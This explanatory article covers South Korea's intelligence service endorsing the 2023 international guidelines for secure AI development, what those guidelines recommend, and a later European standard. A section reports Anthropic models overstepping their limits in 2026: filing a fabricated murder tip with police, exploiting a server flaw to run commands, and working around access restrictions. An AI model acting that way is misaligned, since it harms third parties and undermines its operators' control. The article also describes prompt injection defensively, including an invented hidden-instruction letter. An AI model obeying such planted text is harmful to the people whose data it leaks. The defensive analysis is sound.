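# South Korea's National Intelligence Service and the 2023 Guidelines for Secure AI System Development

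## What the NIS signed in November 2023

*Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* is a 20-page set of non-binding recommendations for organisations that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on how to protect them from attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work and released the text with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on 26 and 27 November 2023. Another 21 agencies signed it. The National Intelligence Service (NIS) is the only Korean agency in the document's list of publishers.

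The NIS is South Korea's intelligence agency, and it also oversees cybersecurity in the public sector. The two jobs overlap, because a foreign hacker in a ministry's network is both an intelligence problem and a technical one. In April 2023, the agency announced that it would take part in Locked Shields, an exercise hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre, with more than 60 people from 11 organisations, including the military and the national gas and electricity companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIS Participates in 'World's Largest' Cyber Defense Exercise for 3 Consecutive Years*. In June, Jung (2023) reported in *Korea's spy agency to release security guidelines on ChatGPT* that the NIS was writing rules on how government departments should use AI chatbots. The NIS has since held a session on the safe use of AI for about 800 information-security officials, according to MLex's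 *South Korea's spy agency convenes AI security officials from public institutions* (2025). The science ministry and the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA) are mainly responsible for security in private companies, and neither of them co-signed the guidelines.

Britain has a similar arrangement. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, but its daily work is advising companies, charities and government bodies publicly. CISA is a civilian agency within the US Department of Homeland Security that coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure such as power and water. It also has a memorandum of understanding with the NIS, and says one purpose of the memorandum is to share best practices on AI policy. In the list of publishers, GCHQ and its Australian counterpart appear through their cyber centres. The NIS also has a cyber centre but is listed under its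 own name, as is the US National Security Agency (NSA).

### Two dates, 18 countries, 23 agencies

Launch-week reports disagree on when the guidelines came out and how many parties backed them. CISA posted its alert on Sunday 26 November, and Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NCSC roll out guidelines for secure AI system development* also dates the release to Sunday. The NCSC's announcement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, is dated Monday 27 November. Neither agency explained the difference. Both dates would fit a single release at midnight in London as Monday began, when it was 7 p.m. on Sunday in Washington, but this is a guess.

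On the Monday afternoon, the NCSC held a launch event for 100 guests from industry, government and partner countries. It announced panellists from Microsoft, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and the British, American, Canadian and German cyber agencies. The announcement mentions no Korean speaker.

The full list of agencies, by country, is as follows.

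| Country | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| Chile | Government CSIRT (the state's computer incident response team) |
| Czech Republic | National Cyber and Information Security Agency |
| Estonia | Information System Authority; National Cyber Security Centre of Estonia |
| France | French Cybersecurity Agency |
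| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security |
| Israel | Israeli National Cyber Directorate |
| Italy | Italian National Cybersecurity Agency |
| Japan | National center of Incident readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity; Secretariat of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy |
| New Zealand | New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre |
| Nigeria | National Information Technology Development Agency |
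| Norway | Norwegian National Cyber Security Centre |
| Poland | Ministry of Digital Affairs; NASK National Research Institute |
| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore |
| South Korea | National Intelligence Service |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre |
| United States | CISA; National Security Agency; Federal Bureau of Investigation |

The 23 agencies, which are the NCSC, CISA and 21 others, come from 18 countries. The United States has three agencies, Estonia, Japan and Poland have two each, and the other 14 countries have one each.

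Some official lists appear to have 22 signatories instead of 23. The NCSC's press release omits Poland's digital ministry, which is listed in the guidelines themselves and in Claire W's *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a blog post the NCSC published the same day. The blog post lists Singapore's agency twice by mistake. A Korean translation on the Australian government's cyber security site, NCSC and CISA's *안전한 AI 시스템 개발을 위한 지침* (2024), puts Estonia's two bodies on one line, so its list has only 22 lines.

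The press made larger errors. Computing's *UK cyber intelligence leads international standard on safe AI software development* says that 21 countries helped formulate the guidelines and 18 signed them, which implies that three declined. The 21 were agencies, and nothing suggests that any country refused. Tech Wire Asia (2023) counted Britain "and 18 other nations" alongside the United States, which would make 20. In CISA's own alert, "co-sealed by 23 domestic and international cybersecurity organizations" could mean 23 agencies besides the two that led the work. The joint press release from CISA and its parent department refers to "21 other agencies and ministries", so the 23 include the two lead agencies.

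### What a co-seal is

An agency that co-seals a document adds its name and emblem to a text led by another agency, as a public endorsement without legal force. The NCSC announced that agencies from 17 other countries would "endorse and co-seal" the guidelines, and it headed its list "signatories". According to SOFTIC, a Japanese software information centre, Japan's cybersecurity centre announced that it had signed. "Signing" is a fair word for co-sealing as long as it isn't taken to mean signing a treaty.

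The guidelines are advice agreed on by agencies, not a treaty that binds states under international law. The text commits no government to any action and has no provision for ratification, monitoring or penalties. Its recommendations are for providers, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. US officials described the guidelines in grander terms. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, called them a "historic agreement", and Akin Gump's *United States, UK, and others Unveil International Agreement on Keeping AI* (2023) quotes a US official on the "first detailed international agreement" of its kind. The same law firm described the agreement as non-binding and its contents as general recommendations.

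The co-seal also did not create a rule inside Korea. In June 2023 the NIS was preparing its own chatbot rules for Korean government departments, but the new guidelines would bind a Korean ministry or company only if a Korean authority wrote them into an instrument of its own. The co-seal could still have influence through the NIS's reputation, provided people knew about it. For example, a security officer in Seoul who wanted to follow the guidelines could point to the agency's name on them.

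The small print fits this reading. The publishers offer the information "as is" and disclaim liability for any loss from its use, except where the law requires otherwise. They add that the document does not endorse any third party's product or service, which is a useful precaution because several of the companies that helped with the text sell AI. The document is also marked TLP:CLEAR, which means that anyone may share it with anyone. The marking comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use to show how far a recipient may pass information on. It matters a little more than usual here because the publishers include an intelligence service. The NIS was lending its name to public advice, and the document is not evidence that any secrets were exchanged.

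The NCSC and CISA, rather than the NIS, are responsible for maintaining the text. Claire W, of the NCSC's cyber policy team, wrote that the NCSC and CISA "commit to regularly reviewing these guidelines", but made no such commitment for the other 21 agencies. A co-sealing agency can still present the guidelines as its own work. The NSA, for example, issued them as one of its Cybersecurity Information Sheets, under a headline that named the NSA before the NCSC and CISA (NSA, 2023).

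### Who wrote the text

Both lead agencies claimed a role in leading the guidelines. The NCSC called them "UK-led" and said it had developed them with CISA, while CISA's director at the time, Jen Easterly, spoke of a collaboration "led by CISA and NCSC". Other co-sealers described the work as British-led. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) presents the text as an NCSC-led product that 23 agencies endorsed, and New Zealand's NCSC, in *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), also credited the UK's NCSC with leading the development.

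Contributing expertise is a separate role again, and the document has a separate list for it. The English edition thanks 17 organisations:

- the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI
- the technology companies Databricks, IBM, Palantir and Scale AI
- the research bodies: the Alan Turing Institute, RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and two Stanford centres, one for AI safety and one for technology and governance

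The list seems to have varied between versions. The Korean translation has 16 names and omits Inflection. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* includes Amazon, which neither edition lists.

No Korean company or institute is on the list, but all 17 organisations on it are British or American. French, German and Japanese organisations are also missing, although their governments' agencies co-sealed the guidelines. The list shows where the NCSC and CISA went for outside expertise, and it doesn't show what the co-sealing agencies did.

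The official record of who wrote the guidelines consists mostly of one phrase. The NCSC stated that it and CISA had developed them "in cooperation with" industry experts and the 21 other agencies, and CISA's press release has nearly the same wording. This could mean writing paragraphs, commenting on a draft, or approving a finished text. The disclaimer is no more precise. It refers to "the NCSC and the authoring organisations" without defining the second group. That group may well include all the publishers, among them the NIS, but wording that limits liability is poor evidence of who wrote the text.

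The guidelines also cite work from some of the co-sealing countries. The reading list at the end, which the NCSC and CISA translation reproduces, includes Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and three publications by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and a footnote cites a guide from Japan's economy ministry. These countries' agencies may have proposed the works, or the British and American drafters may already have known them. The reading list has no Korean publication, although the NIS had been working on AI security rules since the spring. Language may be the reason, since rules written in Korean for Korean ministries would have been of little use to most readers.

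The order of events is clearer for a later document, a statement on security risks in AI supply chains that the NIS joined in March 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *NIS and Overseas Cybersecurity Agencies Announce AI Supply Chain Risks and Mitigation* reported that the Australian Signals Directorate had prepared the recommendations and then asked the NIS to take part. If the 2023 guidelines came about in the same way, the NIS received a largely complete draft from London and agreed to add its name, perhaps after sending comments. This is the most likely account, but it is an inference, and no known source describes any Korean contribution to the drafting.

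The NIS's own account might settle the question, but searches in Korean and English found neither a press release from the agency in late November 2023 nor a Korean news report of the launch. This is weak evidence, since little Korean press coverage from those weeks is searchable, and the NIS may well have issued a notice that is now hard to find. Notices from other co-sealers can still be found. Singapore's agency and the NSA published theirs on 27 November. On 28 November, New Zealand's centre published a statement in which its head, Lisa Fong, gave reasons for taking part, chiefly the need for a common understanding of the risks. Japan's centre announced its signature the same day, along with a provisional Japanese translation.

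No comparable translation by the NIS has surfaced. The only Korean notice of the release to surface is an undated post for Korean users of PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit, titled *안전한 AI 시스템 개발을 위한 지침 (Guidelines for secure AI system development)*. The full Korean text on the Australian site dates from June 2024 and mistranslates "prompt injection", an attack in which text given to a language model makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The translator took "prompt" for the adjective and wrote 신속한 주입 공격, roughly "speedy injection attack". A specialist at the NIS would probably have caught the error, so the agency is unlikely to have checked the translation.

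## What the guidelines ask of AI developers

The guidelines apply an older idea about software to AI, which is that a product's maker should be responsible for its security because the customer usually can't be. The agencies call this "secure by design". A maker that follows it plans for security from the first design decision and stays responsible for the customer's security after the sale. "Secure by default" is a narrower term for a product that arrives with its safest settings already switched on. Ideally, users would have no unsafe settings to choose from. Where they need a choice, the default should be "broadly secure against common threats".

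The principle comes from an earlier guide for software makers by CISA, the NCSC and other agencies. NCSC and CISA repeat its three priorities, which have practical consequences for AI companies:

- **Owning customers' security outcomes.** For example, a provider should give customers good audit logs at no extra charge, so that they can investigate a break-in.
- **"Radical transparency and accountability".** A provider should tell users about known weaknesses and let outside researchers look for more.
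- **Leadership that puts security first.** Senior managers should understand the threats themselves.

All this takes "significant resources", as NCSC and CISA acknowledge, but they argue that it prevents costly redesigns later.

### Why the provider is responsible

The guidelines place responsibility on providers because users "do not typically have sufficient visibility and/or expertise" to judge the risks. For example, a company that buys a chatbot can't inspect the training data, and few of its staff would know what to look for.

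In the simplest arrangement, one provider builds the system and one user types into it. NCSC and CISA note that this is becoming less common, because many providers now build on other companies' models, data and online services. A company in the middle of such a chain is both a user of the model it buys and the provider of the product it sells. Under the guidelines, each provider should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the chain. If it can't remove a risk, it should tell its users what risk they and their own customers are accepting, and how to use the product safely.

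One objection is that a model's maker often doesn't know how its customers will use it, and a mistake that hardly matters in a recipe app could be serious in a benefits office. The guidelines partly allow for this by leaving users some responsibilities and asking the provider to state clearly which ones. Open models are harder to accommodate because their makers may not know who the users are and can't make them install an update. The guidelines have no separate rule for open models. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a later European standard, acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers are less applicable to systems involving open-source models.

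### Why ordinary security is not enough

NCSC and CISA use "AI" to mean machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. These systems still need ordinary security, because attackers can use stolen passwords to break into AI companies, as they can with any other company. Machine learning also has its own weaknesses, and exploiting them is called adversarial machine learning. The weaknesses can be in the model or in the hardware, software, workflows and suppliers around it. An attacker might make a model misclassify things, get it to allow forbidden actions, or extract confidential information from it.

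The guidelines give two examples, prompt injection and data poisoning. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as the same kind of input, so it can follow a line hidden in an email as if it were an instruction. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data or user feedback from which a model learns. For example, an attacker could add mislabelled messages to a spam filter's training data so that the filter lets similar spam through. ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all.

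Attackers can also steal from a model without breaking into the computer that holds it. They may be able to copy what the model does, or reconstruct parts of its training data, by sending it many queries and studying the answers.

### Four stages and 17 headings

NCSC and CISA divide their advice into four stages of an AI system's life.

| Stage | Headings |
|---|---|
| Secure design | Raise staff awareness of threats and risks; Model the threats to your system; Design your system for security as well as functionality and performance; Consider security benefits and trade-offs when selecting your AI model |
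| Secure development | Secure your supply chain; Identify, track and protect your assets; Document your data, models and prompts; Manage your technical debt |
| Secure deployment | Secure your infrastructure; Protect your model continuously; Develop incident management procedures; Release AI responsibly; Make it easy for users to do the right things |
| Secure operation and maintenance | Monitor your system's behaviour; Monitor your system's inputs; Follow a secure by design approach to updates; Collect and share lessons learned |

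**Design** begins with deciding whether AI is the right tool for the task. The provider then models the threats, which means working out how someone could attack the system and how users, the organisation and society would be affected if a component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". If the AI can trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to other systems, the provider should restrict what it can do, with fail-safes outside the AI if necessary. The provider should also treat another company's model as "untrusted third-party code". Some model file formats can run commands when a computer loads them, so the provider should scan the file and open it in an isolated environment. A simpler model may be worth choosing because people can understand and debug it more easily.

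During **development**, the provider should hold its AI suppliers to the same standards as its other software suppliers, and have an alternative ready for critical systems. Its list of assets to protect should include prompts, logs and its own assessments of how the model fails, all of which could help an attacker. It should also record where the training data came from and what the model's limits are. NCSC and CISA expect AI systems to build up a lot of "technical debt", the shortcuts that engineers take to finish sooner and have to fix later, because AI development is fast and few protocols are well established.

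**Deployment** includes the most specific technical measure in the guidelines, which is that the provider should compute and share cryptographic hashes or signatures of a model's files as soon as training ends. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A customer can therefore check that the model it received is the one the provider made, although a model poisoned during training would still pass the check. The provider should release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. Tests for safety or fairness are outside the guidelines' scope. The provider should assume that security incidents will happen, train people to respond to them and keep offline backups.

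In **operation**, the provider should log the system's inputs, within the limits of privacy law, so that it can investigate misuse later. It should also monitor the outputs for sudden or gradual changes. Updates should be automatic by default, but major ones should be treated as new versions and tested again, because even a small change to a prompt can alter how a system behaves. These two recommendations conflict slightly, since an automatic update can change a system that a customer has already tested. The guidelines therefore recommend that providers offer versioned interfaces and let customers preview changes.

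### An invented example: a ministry's document assistant

Suppose a Korean ministry buys an AI assistant from a software company in Seoul to summarise letters from the public and draft replies. The assistant relies on a language model that an outside supplier runs on its own servers. This kind of arrangement is ordinary.

The software company is the provider of the assistant, and the supplier is the provider of the model inside it. The ministry is a user, but it would become a provider too if it had the assistant developed and put it into service under its own name, because the definition of a provider includes public authorities.

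| Stage | Software company | Model supplier | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Plans for letters with hidden instructions; lets the assistant draft replies but not send them; checks the supplier's security | Explains the risks it can't remove; makes the safest settings the default | Decides which documents the assistant may read; trains its staff |
| Development | Documents its prompts and data; protects stored letters; finds a backup supplier | Documents the model's training data, limits and likely failures | Asks for this documentation before buying |
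| Deployment | Tests the assistant with booby-trapped letters; explains where documents go and who can see them; supplies audit logs | Tests the model before release; controls access to it | Keeps the safe settings; adds the assistant to its incident plans |
| Operation | Logs inputs; watches for strange output; tests again when the model changes | Announces changes; offers previews and versioned interfaces | Checks drafts before sending them; reports problems |

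The ministry's column is mostly inferred, because the guidelines contain few instructions for users. The ministry would also have to follow Korea's own rules for public bodies.

Suppose someone sends the ministry a letter with a line in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to include another citizen's address in its reply. The company's filters may miss the line. If the assistant can open only the letter it is answering, it has no access to the address and can't leak it. If it can open other files, it may put the address in the draft, and then only an official who reads the draft before sending it can prevent the leak.

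ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) discusses a similar product, a chatbot that summarises documents. It recommends warning organisations that run the chatbot about hidden instructions, so that they can check incoming PDFs. In one example, the risk is low when a chatbot summarises internal documents and high when an employer uses it for recruitment. The ministry's assistant is closer to the recruitment case because strangers write the letters.

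Hashes would not help the software company here, because the model's files never leave the supplier's servers. The company would have to trust the supplier to tell it which version was running. If it downloaded the model instead, it could check the hash, but it would have to scan and isolate the files.

### When there is no attacker

Most of the guidelines deal with attacks on AI systems. In October 2026, Anthropic, one of the companies thanked in the guidelines, disclosed several cases in which its Claude models caused problems without any sign of an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.

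The best-known case happened on 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted an invented sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page didn't describe the killer. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

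The guidelines cover part of this. Threat modelling should include components that behave unexpectedly, and the advice to restrict an AI's actions applies directly. But that advice calls only for "appropriate restrictions", without specifying whether a developer should list an agent's permitted or prohibited actions. Anthropic listed prohibited actions, and the list did not cover the police form. A list of permitted actions would probably have prevented the false tip, though it would also have limited a test meant to try varied tasks.

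Other headings fit less well. The guidelines recommend "least privilege", or giving only necessary access, but they apply it to access to the AI system's functions, not to what the AI can do on other people's websites. They recommend separating environments that hold sensitive code or data, which protects what is inside those environments, but the harm in Philadelphia occurred outside. They also recommend monitoring for changes in behaviour, but a model that would have filled in forms from the start would show no change.

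The guidelines also set no deadline for notifying outsiders affected by an AI system. The Philadelphia police, who were neither the provider nor a user, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". After the disclosure, US officials said that AI companies must notify affected parties, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026).

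The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Only after the incident, the company switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The guidelines recommend this kind of fail-safe outside the AI "if necessary".

### From advice to a standard

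The obvious criticisms of the guidelines are that they are voluntary and general, and that nobody can measure compliance with them. A provider can ignore them without penalty, and a claim to follow them is hard to disprove. Much of the text describes a careful organisation in sentences such as "You apply good infrastructure security principles", but there is no score or audit to show whether a company fits the description.

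A fair defence of the guidelines is that they were meant as a common baseline. NCSC and CISA acknowledge that not every recommendation will apply to every organisation, and they expect readers to use the text alongside established security practice. Agencies from 18 countries with different laws would probably have struggled to agree on anything stricter. But this doesn't help the ministry in the example if two competing companies both claim to follow the guidelines.

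Britain went further in 2025 with a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI. ETSI published a related technical specification that April and adopted it as a full European standard in December. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* both credit the 2023 guidelines and the British code as foundations of the standard. Seven of the standard's 13 principles cite the guidelines, and it adds a fifth stage to the guidelines' four, for disposing of data and models safely. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* counts 72 trackable items in the April version, which are more detailed than the principles.

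The main change is in the wording. In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Measure | Guidelines (2023) | ETSI standard (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an AI's actions | "Appropriate restrictions" | Only the permissions it needs, after a risk assessment (shall) |
| Models from other companies | Scan and isolate them as untrusted code | Assess the risks and carry out due diligence (shall) |
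| Hashes | Share hashes or signatures once training ends | Release hashes for model components that others receive (shall) |
| Testing before release | "Appropriate and effective" evaluation | Security testing of everything released (shall), by independent testers (should) |
| Logs | Log inputs | Log system and user actions (shall); analyse the logs (should) |
| Major updates | Treat them like new versions | Treat them like new versions and repeat security testing (should) |

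An auditor could easily check some of these requirements, such as whether a developer has released a hash. Testing is harder to judge because the standard has no pass mark, so a weak test could satisfy the wording. The standard is less specific than the guidelines about outside models, since it doesn't cover scanning or isolation.

ETSI's guide to the standard's provisions gives practical examples but does not explain how to verify compliance. ETSI refers readers to a separate specification, TS 104 216, for that. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) also announced a general method for continuously assessing AI systems as they change.

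The standard is clearer than the guidelines about who is responsible for what. It separates developers from "system operators", the organisations that deploy or maintain an AI system in their own infrastructure. If the ministry installed the assistant on its own network, it would probably count as a system operator, and would have to test the assistant before use and keep logs.

ETSI has also given more thought to agents. It defines "excessive agency" as an AI system's ability to act beyond its intended scope, and advises developers to consider "all possible model states, not just the designed or expected ones". The standard still might not have prevented the false murder tip, because it allows an AI the permissions its task requires, and a model whose task is to try things out on random web pages arguably needs to submit forms.

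European standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards. Korea has no such obligation, but a Korean ministry could write the standard into a purchase contract. A supplier that then failed to keep logs or release hashes would breach the contract.

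## Why Korea joined, and why through its intelligence service

No public statement from 2023 has surfaced in which the NIS explains why it joined the guidelines. The NCSC's launch release quotes British and American officials but no Korean ones. The NIS did comment that year on two related pieces of work, its chatbot rules and a warning about North Korean hackers. Several earlier agreements between Korea and the United States and Britain are also on record. None of these comments or agreements mentions the guidelines, so any link between them and the NIS's decision is an inference.

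| Date in 2023 | Event | Korean participant | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April | US-Korea cyber framework | President Yoon Suk Yeol | Not in the White House's summary |
| From April | Work on chatbot rules for officials | NIS | Main subject |
| 17 October | New edition of CISA's secure by design guide | KISA | Also applies to makers of AI software |
| 1–2 November | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England | President Yoon, remotely | Main subject |
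| 9 November | Memorandum with CISA | NIS | An example in one of four items |
| 22 November | UK-Korea Strategic Cyber Partnership | President Yoon | Not mentioned |
| 23 November | Advisory on North Korean supply chain attacks | NIS | Not mentioned |
| 26–27 November | The guidelines | NIS | Main subject |

### Promises to allies

The best-documented explanation is that Korea had promised its allies closer cooperation on cybersecurity. The White House (2023) described the April framework as covering the security of national security networks, defensive capabilities and training. Writing about a follow-up meeting in June, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, quoted further pledges on deterring adversaries, protecting critical infrastructure, fighting cybercrime and securing cryptocurrency (FDD, 2023), but neither list includes AI.

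It first appears in the memorandum of 9 November, which CISA's director and Baek Jong-wook, a deputy director of the NIS, signed under the framework. Three of the four items CISA listed cover responding to threats, supply chains for critical infrastructure, and joint exercises and training. The fourth covers policies for "new technologies such as AI", which fits a joint document on AI security well. But the memorandum didn't oblige the NIS to endorse anything, and the guidelines came out only 17 days later. If the NIS had any time to comment on a draft, the invitation probably came before the signing, and the invitation and the memorandum may have come from the same contacts.

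The British agreement is weaker evidence. Yoon and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, agreed on the cyber partnership during Yoon's state visit. The text, the UK government's *Republic of Korea-UK strategic cyber partnership* (2023), covers technical standards and "cyber and core technologies" but never mentions AI, and it creates no legal obligations. It also keeps the partnership separate from the two countries' Digital Partnership, which covered most AI matters. *The Downing Street Accord*, which the leaders signed on the same visit and the UK government published, lists the cyber partnership under security, and AI safety and AI standards under economic and digital cooperation. A document about the cybersecurity of AI could have gone through either channel, and the NIS's signature suggests it went through the cyber one.

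Korea also had a diplomatic interest in being on the list. The NCSC presented the guidelines as building on the Bletchley summit, and in the accord Korea agreed to co-host a smaller virtual summit. It would have been a little awkward for a co-host of the next summit to be missing from an 18-country document on AI security. In *South Korea and the UK*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, visiting fellow Ha Chae Kyoun wrote that Seoul was becoming "an active stakeholder" in international AI rules and wanted to be a "global pivotal state". Ha was writing about the state visit and did not discuss the guidelines.

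Alliances don't explain the whole list of signatories. The Dutch cyber centre worked on CISA's October guide but did not sign the guidelines in November, although the Netherlands is a NATO ally of both lead countries. Nigeria signed without being a US treaty ally. Close ties probably made an invitation to Korea more likely, but they didn't guarantee that Korea would accept.

### The North Korean threat

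Four days before the guidelines came out, the NIS and the NCSC published a joint warning about North Korean attacks on software supply chains. In such an attack, hackers break into a product or supplier to reach the many organisations that trust it. The warning, *DPRK state-linked cyber actors conduct software supply chain attacks* (2023), describes two cases from March of that year.

One attack involved MagicLine4NX, a program for confirming users' identities. The Record's *North Korean supply chain attacks prompt joint warning from Seoul and London* describes it as widely used in South Korea. The hackers broke into a news outlet's website and hid malicious code in an article, infecting the computers of readers who had a vulnerable version of the program. From those computers, they reached the victim's internal network through a previously unknown flaw in a second product, which connected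 that network to the internet-facing one. The product's security policy then blocked an attempt to send data back out, which could have leaked large amounts of internal information.

The other case involved 3CX, a company that makes office phone software. Hackers got into its network and added malicious code to its desktop app, which customers downloaded through the normal channels. On Windows, the code waited at least seven days before fetching its next instructions. Security software detected the malicious update quickly, which limited the damage.

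These cases carry over to AI fairly well, though not completely. A company that downloads a language model trusts its supplier much as a 3CX customer did. The infected 3CX installer carried a valid digital signature, so it would have passed a signature check, much as a poisoned model passes a hash check. Both documents also recommend training staff, identifying threats and limiting access.

But the advisory describes nothing like prompt injection or data poisoning, and neither of its cases involves an attack on an AI system. Its technical advice is to install updates, use two-factor authentication and watch for unusual network traffic, none of which is specific to AI. North Korea gave the NIS a strong reason to work with the NCSC on supply chains, but less clearly a reason to endorse guidelines on AI.

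### Rules for officials and a cheap endorsement

The NIS's chatbot rules are better evidence that the agency cared about AI itself. It began work on them in April 2023 with outside experts, and told Jung that it wanted government to benefit from the technology while limiting the complications. The main worries were leaks of personal or work information and realistic fake news. One of the experts, Kwon Tae-kyoung of Yonsei University, argued that people should use AI "on the basis of security policies". The NIS also expected to keep updating the rules, so a detailed text by British and American specialists would have helped it.

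However, the NIS was writing for officials who use chatbots, while the guidelines are for people who build AI systems. A chapter on securing training data would not help much an official deciding whether to paste a citizen's letter into ChatGPT. The guidelines would be more useful to a ministry commissioning its own system, but no source from 2023 shows that the NIS wanted them for this purpose.

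Signing also committed the NIS to very little, since the non-binding text didn't require Korea to pass a law, spend money or inspect anyone. This could also explain why the decision left so little trace. An agency that regards an endorsement as routine has little need to announce it, although by March 2026 the NIS was publicly announcing a joint AI document, as The Asia Business Daily reported. The NIS therefore had little reason to refuse, but the same was true of every other agency invited.

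The most likely explanation combines several of these reasons. The NIS was already working on the subject and signing agreements with the partners that asked it to endorse the guidelines, and endorsing them required little of it. North Korea matters mostly because it made those partnerships so active.

### Why the NIS and not KISA

In Korea, the NIS handles public-sector security, and the science ministry and KISA handle private-sector security. This division was visible in autumn 2026, after attacks on financial firms exposed about 100,000 cases of personal information. The NIS asked some 2,100 public institutions to check their security against its list (The Korea Times, *NIS asks 2,100 public institutions to conduct emergency cybersecurity checks*, 2026), while the science ministry inspected major private-sector infrastructure (Bahk, *Korea mulls creation of cross-gov't cybersecurity command*,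 2026).

In practice, the division between public and private networks is less clear. The law on critical infrastructure covers finance, telecoms, transport and energy as well as public administration, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. The Asia Business Daily's *Gave More Power to the NIS* reports that a serious hack involves the NIS, the science ministry, KISA, the privacy regulator and the police all at once.

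The guidelines fit this arrangement badly, because most AI providers are companies, which are mainly the science ministry's responsibility. The NIS has more direct influence over the public bodies that buy from those companies. Its advice extends beyond the public sector, though. The advisory of 23 November warned about attacks on banks and defence companies, and asked any Korean organisation that suspected a break-in to contact the NIS.

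KISA also had a good claim to sign. It was the Korean partner in CISA's October 2023 joint guide to secure by design. The NSA (2023) listed KISA among the agencies that wrote the guide with CISA, and added that the recommendations also applied to makers of AI software and models. It is slightly uncertain whether KISA "co-sealed" the guide, because CISA used that word for the agencies behind the first edition and said only that the new one had "benefitted from insights and partnerships" with Korea and others. Either way, KISA had publicly backed security advice for AI developers almost six weeks before the NIS did.

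KISA presented this as part of the same American alliance. According to The Asia Business Daily's *KISA Listed as Co-Author of 'Security Internalization Guide'*, the agency reviewed the guide with the science ministry as a follow-up to the April framework. Choi Kwang-hee, the head of its incident response centre, also planned a Korean version for domestic software makers, which is roughly the follow-up that the AI guidelines needed in Korea.

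Korea is the only country on the NSA's October list that backed the November guidelines through an entirely different agency. Germany, Israel, Singapore and the Czech Republic, for example, used the same agency both times. One possible reason is that CISA led the October guide, while the NCSC, which was already working with the NIS on the North Korean advisory, led the guidelines. CISA was also working more closely with the NIS. The two had led a joint group on critical infrastructure since June, with the science ministry as a participant, and their new memorandum mentioned AI.

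This would explain why the NIS signed, but not why it signed alone. The science ministry was interested in the subject. Jung Chang-lim (2023), the head of its cybersecurity bureau, wrote about it in July in *Cybersecurity in the era of conversational AI*. Japan signed through both its cybersecurity centre and its science policy secretariat, so a country could bring in both kinds of expertise. According to SOFTIC, the Japanese centre also connected the guidelines to wider AI policy by presenting them as a supplement to the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on rules for advanced AI. A second Korean signature, from the science ministry or KISA, would have made the guidelines look more relevant to Korean companies. It is unknown whether anyone proposed one.

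### The argument over the NIS's role

When the guidelines came out, Korean politicians were already arguing about how much power over cybersecurity the NIS should have. The governing People Power Party supported a bill that would place a cybersecurity centre under the NIS director's control. A week after the launch, The Korea Times (2023) reported the argument of Yu Eui-dong, the party's chief policymaker, that North Korea had stolen information without South Korea noticing and that the country needed a "control tower" for cybersecurity. The opposition Democratic Party feared that the bill would let the agency spy on ordinary people.

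The NIS's knowledge of attackers is the best argument for giving it a leading role. The agency attributed most hacking attempts against the public sector to North Korea at a July 2023 briefing held by Baek, the deputy director who signed the memorandum with CISA, according to The Asia Business Daily. An agency that investigates these attacks learns which weaknesses hackers exploit. The NIS also has foreign partners. Kim Kyu-hyun, then its director, promised to work with overseas and private organisations when he opened a cooperation centre in 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIS Opens Cybersecurity Cooperation Center for 'Public-Private Joint Response'*.

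This argument is weaker for AI than for ordinary hacking, because in 2023 much of the expertise on attacking and defending models was in companies and universities. The NCSC and CISA turned to 17 outside organisations for help, and the NIS brought in academics for its chatbot rules.

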